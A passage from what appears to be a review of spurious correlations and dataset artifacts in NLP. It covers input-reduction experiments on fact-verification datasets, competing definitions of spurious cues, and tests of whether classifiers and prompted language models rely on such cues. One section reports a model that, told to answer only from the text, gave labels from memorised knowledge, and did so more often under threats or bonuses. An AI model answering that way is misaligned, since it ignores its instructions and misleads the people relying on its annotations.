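On COVIDFACT, supported claims stay much longer than refuted ones after reduction, and the random versions have the same difference because their lengths are matched. A classifier trained on random tokens could therefore beat the majority label by answering "supported" for long fragments, so the 74.8 percent doesn't cleanly measure how well random words alone predict the label.

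Because both kinds of fragment have the same lengths, length alone can't explain why reduced claims score higher. The difference could come from the words themselves, from how they were chosen, or both, and comparing reduced claims with random fragments can't separate these effects, as the toy example showed.

### Fragments that keep the salient word

Some fragments also predict the label for a sensible reason. On COVIDFACT, the salient word remained in 165 of the test claims that the old classifier labeled correctly. Suppose a new classifier gets those 165 right and labels the other 239 test claims "refuted". If 68 percent of those 239 are refuted, as in the test split overall, its accuracy will be about 81 percent, almost exactly the actual score.

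The same strategy would also come close to the actual accuracy on random tokens. The salient word would remain in about 29 percent of claims, giving an accuracy of about 77 percent, compared with the actual 74.8 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier always uses the salient word correctly, but it shows that the COVIDFACT scores could arise without hidden patterns or leakage. Half of the correctly labeled fragments still contain the word that a person would need to label them, and the average accuracy combines them with the nonsensical half.

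COVIDFACT's design limits how well patterns in the dataset could predict labels for the nonsensical half of the reduced claims. Without the salient word, the remaining tokens fit both the true and the false version of a claim, so the best guess is usually "refuted", the majority label. If a new classifier did much better than that on these fragments, the extra accuracy would have to come from how the fragments were selected.

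### The VITAMINC puzzle

The synthetic part of VITAMINC should be the hardest place to find label-predictive cues in claims. Its writers started with a claim and evidence from FEVER, edited the evidence to reverse the label, and then wrote a second claim that had the original label with the new evidence. If the original label was "supported", the result is a set of four examples:

| | Original evidence | Edited evidence |
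|---|---|---|
| Original claim | supported | refuted |
| New claim | refuted | supported |

A claim-only classifier gives a claim the same label both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy on complete sets is therefore exactly 50 percent, however it uses the wording. The same is true of a classifier that sees only the evidence. The sizes of all three splits are divisible by four, as they would be if every set were complete.

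Yet VITAMINC's claims shrank the most, to an average of 2.4 tokens on the test split, and the new classifier still labeled 90.7 percent of the fragments correctly. VITAMINC has no claim-only cues, so patterns in the claims alone can't explain this accuracy. A high score on FEVER or COVIDFACT in the same retraining test therefore can't show that such cues produced it.

One remaining explanation is that the evidence stays intact, so a classifier can check whether the few tokens left in the claim match it, as "otle tut" matches the sentence about Aristotle as a tutor. This matching is a valid statistical pattern because it predicts the label on new examples, but it is also a rough version of the real task.

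The results for random tokens fit this explanation fairly well. If one token in each claim determined the label, 2.4 random tokens out of 10.7 would include it about 22 percent of the time. A classifier that guessed otherwise would be 61 percent accurate. The actual accuracy of 72.2 percent suggests that several tokens in a claim are often useful, or that length helps predict the label.

The other explanation is leakage, where the reduction itself adds information about the label. The loop reduces the same claim twice, once next to each piece of evidence, and can keep different tokens each time. The full claim can't predict the label because it is the same in both cases, but the fragments can. Refuted claims on VITAMINC end up slightly shorter than supported ones, and this difference must come from the reduction because the full claims are identical.

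### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi don't report the following experiments, most of which would need only their existing datasets and models.

The most informative test is to train a classifier on the fragments without the evidence. A fragment can't contain more information about the label than the full claim, unless the way it was selected adds some. On VITAMINC, any accuracy reliably above 50 percent would therefore be leakage from the selection. On FEVER, where BERT scored 61.7 percent on full claims without evidence, a similar score on fragments would support the idea that they carry cues found in the claim alone, while a much higher score would point to leakage.

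With VITAMINC, a fragment that the loop produced alongside the original evidence can also be paired with the edited evidence, which reverses the correct label. A classifier that matches tokens to evidence should often change its answer, while one that has learned the loop's code should keep it.

A third experiment is to choose the words without using the model's prediction. A fixed rule could keep the same number of words from every claim, choosing those most strongly linked to any label in the training split. If classifiers trained on these fragments did as well as those trained on reduced claims, leakage would no longer be needed to explain the result. Another option is to test on the reduced claims but train the new classifier on randomly chosen tokens from each claim, as EVAL-X does with pixels. The number of tokens would have to vary independently of the label, or the classifier could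 still learn to use length.

The simplest check, which requires no training, is to count how often each fragment's words occur with each label in the original training claims. If "is associated" is a real cue for "refuted", the share of refuted claims among those containing it should be higher than the overall 68 percent. This is open to doubt because COVIDFACT makes each false claim by replacing words in a true one, so the phrase stays in the false version unless it is among the words replaced. A share close to 68 percent would mean that the phrase on its own is no cue, and that the classifier's 0.904 confidence came from the evidence, from the phrase and the evidence combined, or from overconfidence.

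## Which label correlations count as spurious?

Even if the phrase "is associated" predicts the label "refuted" in COVIDFACT, whether a classifier should use it depends on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause. For example, high tides and bright nights tend to occur together because both depend on the moon, so lighting up the sky would not raise the tide.

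Machine learning researchers rarely use this causal definition, according to Bell and Wang's 2024 review, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The papers they reviewed objected to a correlation for one of four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or using it causes social harm. The phrase "is associated" looks irrelevant to whether a claim is true, and no person would rely on it. But if it is a valid statistical pattern, it works on new data from the same dataset.

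### The case against every single-word cue

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word. They argue that all language understanding tasks should meet this condition, because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negative movie review through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

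They accept that the word "amazing" is useful to a program that only sorts reviews. Their objection applies when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language.

Real datasets don't meet the condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of biased writing to explain why. In the model, a person draws examples from an unbiased source, where a word occurs equally often with positive and negative labels. Whenever the word comes with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. The share of examples in the source that contain the word is f.

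A single draw gives a positive example with the word with probability f/2. With probability fr/2, the person rejects the draw and starts over. The probability P₊ of ending up with a positive example that contains the word is therefore

P₊ = f/2 + (fr/2) × P₊, which gives P₊ = f / (2 − fr).

For a negative example with the word, the same reasoning gives

P₋ = f(1 − r) / (2 − fr).

Among the examples that contain the word, the share with a positive label is

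p(positive | word) = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 0.5 when r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. When r = 0.5, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.667. This matches a direct count, since if the person rejects half of 100 negative examples and none of 100 positive ones, 100 of the remaining 150 are positive. The word's frequency f cancels out, so the same bias skews rare and common words equally.

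Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. If p = 1/(2 − r) and n examples contain the word, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. (The paper's formula squares p(1 − p), apparently by mistake.) With r = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.047 for 100 examples and 0.0047 for 10,000, so the observed share converges on 0.667 rather than 0.5 as n grows.

### Why larger datasets show more artifacts

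To find out whether a word's skew could be chance, Gardner and colleagues calculate a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ expected from chance alone. Suppose 55 percent of a word's occurrences are in positive examples, where 50 percent would be expected. Then z = 0.05/0.025 = 2 with 400 occurrences, and z = 0.05/0.005 = 10 with 10,000. With 10,000 occurrences, the skew is far too large to be chance.

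Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. They tested about 28,000 different words, so they tightened the significance threshold to require a z of about 5 or more. At that threshold, a word that occurs 100 times has a significant correlation if about 57 percent of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36 percent.

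Many words passed, including frequent ones with only slight skews. "For" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) ranks such words low because their skews are small.

The number of words that pass the significance test is a poor measure of a dataset's bias, because it also depends on the dataset's size. Far fewer words passed in a random sample of 24 percent of SNLI, although the writers' habits were the same. A slight skew in a single word also helps a classifier very little, however certain the skew is.

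Gardner and colleagues therefore tested whether trained models had learned to associate these words with labels. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, leaving out any that occurred fewer than 20 times. They gave each word to a model on its own, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. An ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI gave the associated label a higher average probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment.

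These one-word inputs resemble the fragments from input reduction, but Gardner and colleagues chose them by their frequencies in the dataset, without using the model's predictions, so selection leakage can't explain the shifts. The shifts are good evidence that models respond to label-predictive words in near-meaningless inputs. They are modest, though, and they average over some meaningful words, such as "nobody". Gardner and colleagues also caution that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

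### Pizza and sushi

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups very different correlations together. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences like "The pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a plain insult.

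Eisenstein calls it counterfactual invariance when changing a word would not change the correct label. He uses a small artificial grammar to show that this property is independent of whether the word predicts the label.

A word can predict the label even though changing the word never changes the label. Suppose half of all reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and 75 percent of the pizza reviews and 25 percent of the sushi reviews are positive. "Pizza" then strongly predicts the positive label, but swapping one food for the other in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment.

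A word can also matter without predicting anything on its own. Suppose a dataset contains these four sentences equally often:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | negative |

Suppose four sentences pair "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing". Each of these words occurs once with each label, so none of them predicts it, yet replacing "was" with "wasn't" always reverses the label. Similarly, in the synthetic part of VITAMINC, a real dataset, no word in the claims predicts the label, but a classifier still needs the claims to determine it.

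The table also shows how unusual a competency problem is. It would require people to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". If the frequencies differ, at least one word becomes predictive, even if nobody involved is biased in the ordinary sense. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so in practice almost every word correlates with the label to some extent.

Eisenstein concludes that correlation alone can't identify the harmful cues. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the label, such as changing the actors named in a movie review. The cues to worry about are those that predict the label anyway. They are also the most likely to fail on other data. For example, taste in food varies between groups of reviewers more than the meaning of "delicious" does.

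Judging what would happen to the label if a word changed is a better guide than the single-word rule for deciding which cues to remove, but it is harder to apply because each judgment requires knowledge of the task. Gardner and colleagues' test is still useful for listing candidates, since anyone can calculate a z-statistic for 28,000 words.

### Words that are needed but not sufficient

Negation is one of the strongest cues in SNLI and FEVER, but it can also be necessary for determining the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, which nobody could work out if the word "not" were blanked out.

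They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

The title "Titanic" in a movie review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, since removing or adding it hardly ever changes the sentiment. "Not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both words count as spurious. They admit that context can override almost any feature, which would make nearly every feature spurious under a strict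 reading of the definition.

That conclusion is close to Gardner and colleagues' position, but Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model should ignore "Titanic" and use "not". Using "not" is a mistake only if the model answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears, whatever else the sentences contain.

The probabilities are averages, so single examples can differ from them. If the premise says a woman was happy and the hypothesis says she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from "angrily", and "not" is unnecessary. Estimating the averages properly would require people to relabel many edited sentences, so Joshi and colleagues mostly rely on judgment.

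### Why single words are an arbitrary limit

If no single word should predict the label, the same argument should apply to pairs of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make this point with a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still get a perfect training score by memorizing the four pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive because the text contains "very good".

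Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding negative texts that contain "very good", and the same problem would then arise with groups of three words. Once a dataset is balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text, nothing in the texts predicts the label, so a model has nothing to learn from them. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

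Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable. People fill in missing context with what is usually true. Someone who asks who the US president is wants the name of the current one, although the right answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or a television series. A model that had learned no such defaults would be worse at understanding language. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

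Defaults can also lead a model to give a confident answer that the text doesn't support. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on movie reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could have been pleased or disappointed, but the model labeled the sentence "positive" with 99.99 percent confidence. They suggest letting models decline to answer in such cases. This is only one example, but classifiers also give confident labels to nonsensical fragments that don't settle the question.

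### Two fragments under each view

The positions lead to different answers about "nothing do", the fragment left from the claim that epistemology "has nothing to do with" the rationality of belief. Under Gardner and colleagues' definition, any link between "nothing" and "refuted" is spurious, whatever the word means. The link is not spurious under Eisenstein's test, because replacing "nothing" with "something" would make the claim true.

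Joshi and colleagues' distinction between necessary and sufficient features describes this fragment best. "Nothing" is necessary for the label but not sufficient, since "Epistemology has nothing to do with baking" is true. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's classifier was right to use the word, but it should not have had a confidence of 0.946 after reduction had removed what epistemology supposedly has nothing to do with.

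The views largely agree on the second fragment, "ators for av irus", which comes from the claim that the Raspberry Pi was "about to avoid ventilators for coronavirus victims". No person can name a cue in the fragment, and changing "ventilators" or "coronavirus" would almost never turn the refuted claim into a supported one. If the fragment's tokens predict "refuted", they are the kind of cue that Eisenstein considers harmful and Joshi and colleagues call irrelevant.

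It is uncertain whether individual tokens predict the label in COVIDFACT, where 68 percent of training claims are refuted. If a token occurs in 100 of those claims, at least 76 of the 100 must be refuted for the excess to be significant at the 5 percent level, and correcting for the thousands of other tokens would raise that threshold. The dataset is small enough that real but moderate cues could easily go undetected.

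Single-token counts would also miss cues that depend on a combination, such as "for" next to a certain kind of evidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument applies here because the classifier receives all the evidence along with the fragment. A fragment could therefore carry a valid statistical pattern even if every token in it passed Gardner and colleagues' test.

### Is the model using the cue?

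A cue can be in the data without the model relying on it. A common test is to collect examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, but the results depend heavily on which examples are used. Joshi and colleagues took models trained on MNLI and tested them on pairs whose hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise but does not follow from it. High overlap is a cue for entailment, so a model that relies on it should fail on these pairs. RoBERTa-large correctly labeled 93.6 percent of such pairs from MNLI but only 56.2 percent of those from HANS, a dataset designed to expose this shortcut. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

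A more direct method is to edit the cue out of an example while keeping the correct label the same, then measure how the model's answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this in *UNMASK*. They gave MNLI examples without labels to the language model GPT-4o, which proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a line of code that checks a text for the pattern. They then removed duplicates and faulty code, tested which patterns predicted a label in two separate parts of a 5,000-example sample, and kept the top ten.

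GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. A classifier counted as using a pattern if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points on average. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it, and the drop is in percentage points.

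| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop (BERT) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | both |
| Negative word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
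| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong cue in the data need not affect the model. This evidence is weak because the test had only 27 pairs. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as the 7.9-point drop for negative words, which a test with 421 pairs confirmed. The fourth row is stronger evidence. On the same 78 pairs, BERT's probability fell clearly while RoBERTa's showed no sign of falling (p = 0.91), although both models had learned from the same data.

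The test has two other weaknesses. An edit often removed several patterns at once, so the drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. Some edits also changed the meaning, and a human reviewer found that only 45 of 50 NLI edits clearly kept the original label.

In two sets of movie reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found that words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but BERT used none of the 13 patterns they could test. They expected this because such words express the sentiment the task is about. BERT may still use sentiment words, however. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edit could replace "terrible" with another negative word, and a model that adds up positive and negative words would give the same answer.

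In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) studied programs that detect whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They changed only the formatting of the texts, which left the meaning intact. In three collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts kept the short lines of their original files, while the machine texts typically ran for hundreds of characters without a line break. Four formatting features were enough to separate the human texts from the machine texts almost perfectly.

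Researchers gave the machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of the human ones without changing a word. As a placebo, they reformatted the same abstracts in the machine style to measure how much reformatting itself affects a detector. UNMASK's criteria include no such comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, human formatting lowered one public detector's "machine" score by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the placebo did, and a second detector's by 0.12 to 0.14 more. The score from a third detector, RADAR, hardly changed.

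In another collection, about a quarter of the machine texts had line breaks and none of the human ones did. Removing the line breaks to match the human formatting raised the first detector's "machine" score by 0.17 relative to the placebo, as expected if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing. None of the three detectors had been trained on these collections, so a model's reliance on a cue can also come from data other than the collection it is tested on.

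Input reduction shows that a fact-verification classifier can keep its answer with only "is associated" left, but not whether it relies on that phrase in the full claim. The classifier may have used "higher" in the full claim and switched to other words once "higher" was removed. A direct test would replace "is associated with" with "is linked to" in full COVIDFACT claims and compare the effect with that of a similar harmless change elsewhere in the same claims. If the probability of "refuted" fell more after the first edit than after the second, the classifier would be relying on the phrase.

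## Do large language models use such cues without being trained on the dataset?

The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in the fact-verification experiments learned from thousands of labeled examples in each dataset. Many people now do the same task by giving a large language model instructions, the claim and the evidence. A model used this way has not been fitted to FEVER's labels, so it has had no direct training in the link between "did not" and "refuted".

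A prompted model can still learn a cue in three ways. The dataset itself may have been part of the huge text collection the model learned to predict during pretraining. The prompt may include a few solved examples that contain the cue (this is few-shot prompting; zero-shot prompting includes no examples). Or the model may have learned generally how people write tests, such as the kinds of wrong answers they tend to invent.

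### Style and truth

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well style alone distinguishes the true answers from the false ones. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer: the number of negative words, whether it opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length and the variety of words.

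The classifier labeled 68.9 percent of answers correctly without the questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing the count of negative words lowered its accuracy to 62.5 percent, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one percentage point. "Nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Negation predicts the label "refuted" in FEVER, but here it predicts a true answer, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that nothing happens. A model that answered from factual knowledge would choose many of the same answers as the classifier.

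To remove the cue, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pair that most reinforced the overall difference in style, then restored any pairs they could without exceeding a set limit. The style classifier scored 52.2 percent on the remaining 476 pairs.

Cleaning the benchmark hardly changed how it ranks models. Across 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the full and cleaned versions was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. For random subsets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961, and 8 percent of the subsets fell below 0.915. The ranking could stay stable even if the models used style, because models that all benefited from it equally would keep their order.

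Namjoo and colleagues found clearer effects when they trained on TruthfulQA. They built classifiers on the internal representations of nine language and text-embedding models, then tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the style of the benchmark's true ones. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7 percent after training on the full benchmark and 45.0 percent after training on the cleaned version. On ordinary new questions, the scores were 63.4 and 61.1 percent, too close to distinguish. This is evidence that training on TruthfulQA teaches the cue, but it doesn't show that prompted models use it.

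### Answering without the question

Hiding the question and showing only the answer options is a more direct test. For a prompted model, it is the closest equivalent of a hypothesis-only classifier. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning with four options per question. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model generated the wrong ones, so a difference in writing style could explain much of that score.

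The researchers found little sign of memorization. In one check, they showed the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. Across all such checks, the models beat the baseline only once, and only slightly. However, the prompts contained 5 to 25 solved examples, which could have shown the models a cue.

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples from which a model could learn the cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), all 12 models given such prompts scored well above chance from the answer options alone, without seeing the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

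Some of this success came from shallow cues. One question was which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Given only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose "car engine" over "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" because the engine was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

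In other cases, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or guessed the hidden question. When a model's written reasoning on ARC proposed a question, that question matched the original for 83 percent of correct answers and 9 percent of wrong ones. The models may have seen some of these questions in pretraining, and written reasoning can omit a cue that influenced the answer. Still, working out the question takes more skill than counting negative words, so a high options-only score doesn't by itself show that a dataset has an artifact.

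In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested newer models on an exam for Ukrainian judges. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 11,990 four-option questions from the options alone, eight times each in random orders. He dropped every question it got right five or more times and gave the options from the remaining 8,128 to other models.

Some models favor a particular answer position, which can raise their score if the correct answer is often there. The last column gives the accuracy that each model's preferences for A, B, C or D alone would produce. All figures are percentages.

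| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4 | 24.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B looks better than chance only because it answered "A" 92 percent of the time. Of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering, only the first four in the table scored more than about 3 points above what their position preferences alone would produce. Haiku, whose answers were used for the filtering, scored below chance because the filter had kept the questions on which the option it preferred was wrong. As with input reduction, selecting material by one model's answers had an effect specific to that model.

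The strongest models probably relied more on legal knowledge than on style. Always choosing the option with the most words would score only 30.1 percent on the full exam. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" (correct) and "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from Ukraine's Civil Code, so a model that has learned the code can recognize it without seeing the question.

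The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models could also have memorized it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 percent of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone than the others. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain its score.

On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent from the options without the question, slightly below chance. Those options refer to statements in the question (for example, "i and iii"), so they contain nothing to recognize. Ovcharov did not test people, and a Ukrainian lawyer might also do well from the options alone.

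### Finding the claim in the evidence

The options-only tests concern exams. For fact verification, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied nine datasets of claims paired with documents, but not FEVER, VITAMINC or COVIDFACT. They had GPT-4o-mini explain and label about 30,400 examples with no solved examples in the prompt, then analyzed the roughly 24,100 explanations that led to the correct label.

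The most common strategy by far was finding a passage that directly stated or contradicted the claim. Combining information from several places was rarer overall, although one dataset of news summaries required it about half the time. Step-by-step checking occurred in at most 0.9 percent of examples in any dataset.

A prompted model can match the wording of a claim to a passage in any dataset, because this requires no knowledge of the dataset's statistical patterns. Matching is often the right method, but it fails when different wording has the same meaning or similar wording has different meanings. For example, a specialized verification model rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the boiling point as 212°F, which is the same temperature.

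The analysis probably overstates how easy the datasets are. Rao and Callison-Burch discarded the 21 percent of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label, which may have removed many that needed harder reasoning. They also examined only one model's explanations, and another model might solve the same examples differently.

### Labels from memory

A large language model can also give a label that neither the text nor any cue in it supports, because it learned the answer in training. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about ordinary people with these names and asked three models for each person's occupation, age bracket and country. They instructed the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". For comparison, they used the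 same texts with invented names.

Under the standard instructions, no model answered from memory when the text contradicted what it knew about the famous person. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes did when the text didn't give the answer. For example, given only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it labeled her occupation "entertainment". Compared with invented names, famous names raised the rate of answers from memory by 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age and 6.8 for country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never answered these questions from memory.

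Adding either of two sentences to the instructions made GPT-5.6 Luna's behavior worse. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project increased the effect on occupation by 8.7 points, and a promised bonus for every specific label increased it by 12.4 points. The warning may have backfired because the remembered answers were nearly always true. Under the standard instructions, 354 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported labels were correct for the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have revealed few errors.

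Famous names had a small effect on how Gemini 3.8 Flash rated job applicants. When it rated the leadership of applicants whose profiles mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised the average from 1.08 to 1.36 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Remembered knowledge is about the world, while a cue in the dataset reflects the habits of the people who made it. Changing the name is a good way to tell the two apart. In Wang and Song's texts, names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person had no effect on the three attributes, so GPT-5.6 Luna must have recognized the individual. A cue such as "failed to" would still predict "refuted" in FEVER if every name in the claims were replaced.

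Claim-only tests are harder to interpret for large language models than for the small network that Schuster and colleagues trained from scratch, because large models have already learned facts from other text. A model that has learned that Kauai is in Hawaii can reject the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island without seeing the evidence or using any artifact. VITAMINC mostly avoids this problem because each claim appears with two different labels, and memorized facts can favor only one of them.

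### Unreadable text that still has a meaning

Language models can also extract meaning from some text that looks like nonsense. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that people find unreadable but models can translate back into ordinary sentences. They shuffled a sentence's words and inserted exclamation marks, then changed one token at a time, using gradients to suggest replacements. They kept the version from which two small models were most likely to reconstruct the original sentence.

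One original sentence says that GoldMine Inc.'s stock price rose 20 percent last week. Its unreadable version mixes code fragments and German words with "stock", "GoldMine" and "20%".

Duan and colleagues then asked ordinary questions about the strings. One set was about invented entities, so models couldn't answer from memory, and the other was 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

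| Version of the text | Invented entities | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
| Result of the search | 80 | 54 |

The search therefore restored much of what shuffling had destroyed, even for models not used in the search. The strings were also useful for training. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 instructions rewritten in this way, each with its normal answer. These models won 47 to 52 percent of the time against the same models trained on readable instructions, where 50 percent means equal quality.

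Ordinary keywords carried much of the meaning. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse. They also found that removing a remaining original word usually changed a model's internal representation more than removing an added token.

A model can recover from the GoldMine string that the price rose by 20 percent, but it can't recover the content deleted from a reduced claim. The words "is associated" don't indicate whether the risk of respiratory distress was higher or lower, and any link between them and the label "refuted" is only a correlation. Duan and colleagues' results therefore don't support the idea that reduced claims carry a hidden message.

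### Has anyone reduced claims for a large language model?

No published study appears to have repeated Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's experiment with a large generative model. The closest work shortens prompts for other purposes.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, deleted tokens from prompts one at a time for as long as Pythia-6.9B, a model that continues text, produced exactly the same continuation. Some prompts were Wikipedia passages, and others were unreadable 10-token strings that a search had found to produce the same continuations. They could shorten 73 percent of the unreadable strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. But a continuation often depends mostly on the last few words, while a label can depend on a word anywhere in the claim. When a passage about an appeal to the government for extra funding ended in "a third", for example, the model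 wrote "of which would come from the Treasury".

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the solved examples in a prompt but left the new task intact. They tested six models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on turning programming requests into logical formulas. On average, the researchers could delete 65.3 percent of the examples' characters without changing the output. The output depended mainly on the identifiers and formulas that showed the required format. This shows that the examples contained redundant text, but each shortened prompt had to work for only two test tasks.

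*FrugalPrompt* (2025) describes a much milder cut than the one that removed 85 percent of the tokens from refuted COVIDFACT claims. A small BERT model scores the importance of each token in a prompt, and removing 20 percent of the prompt left most models' performance unchanged on four tasks.

The RoBERTa results may not carry over to prompted models. RoBERTa could learn from its training data that about two thirds of COVIDFACT's claims are refuted, while a model that has never seen the dataset has no basis for preferring that label. A prompt can also allow the answer "cannot determine". Two of Wang and Song's three models reliably chose this answer for occupation, age and country when the text did not mention them. With that option, input reduction might stop as soon as it deletes the salient word.

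## How do these cues mislead people who read explanations?

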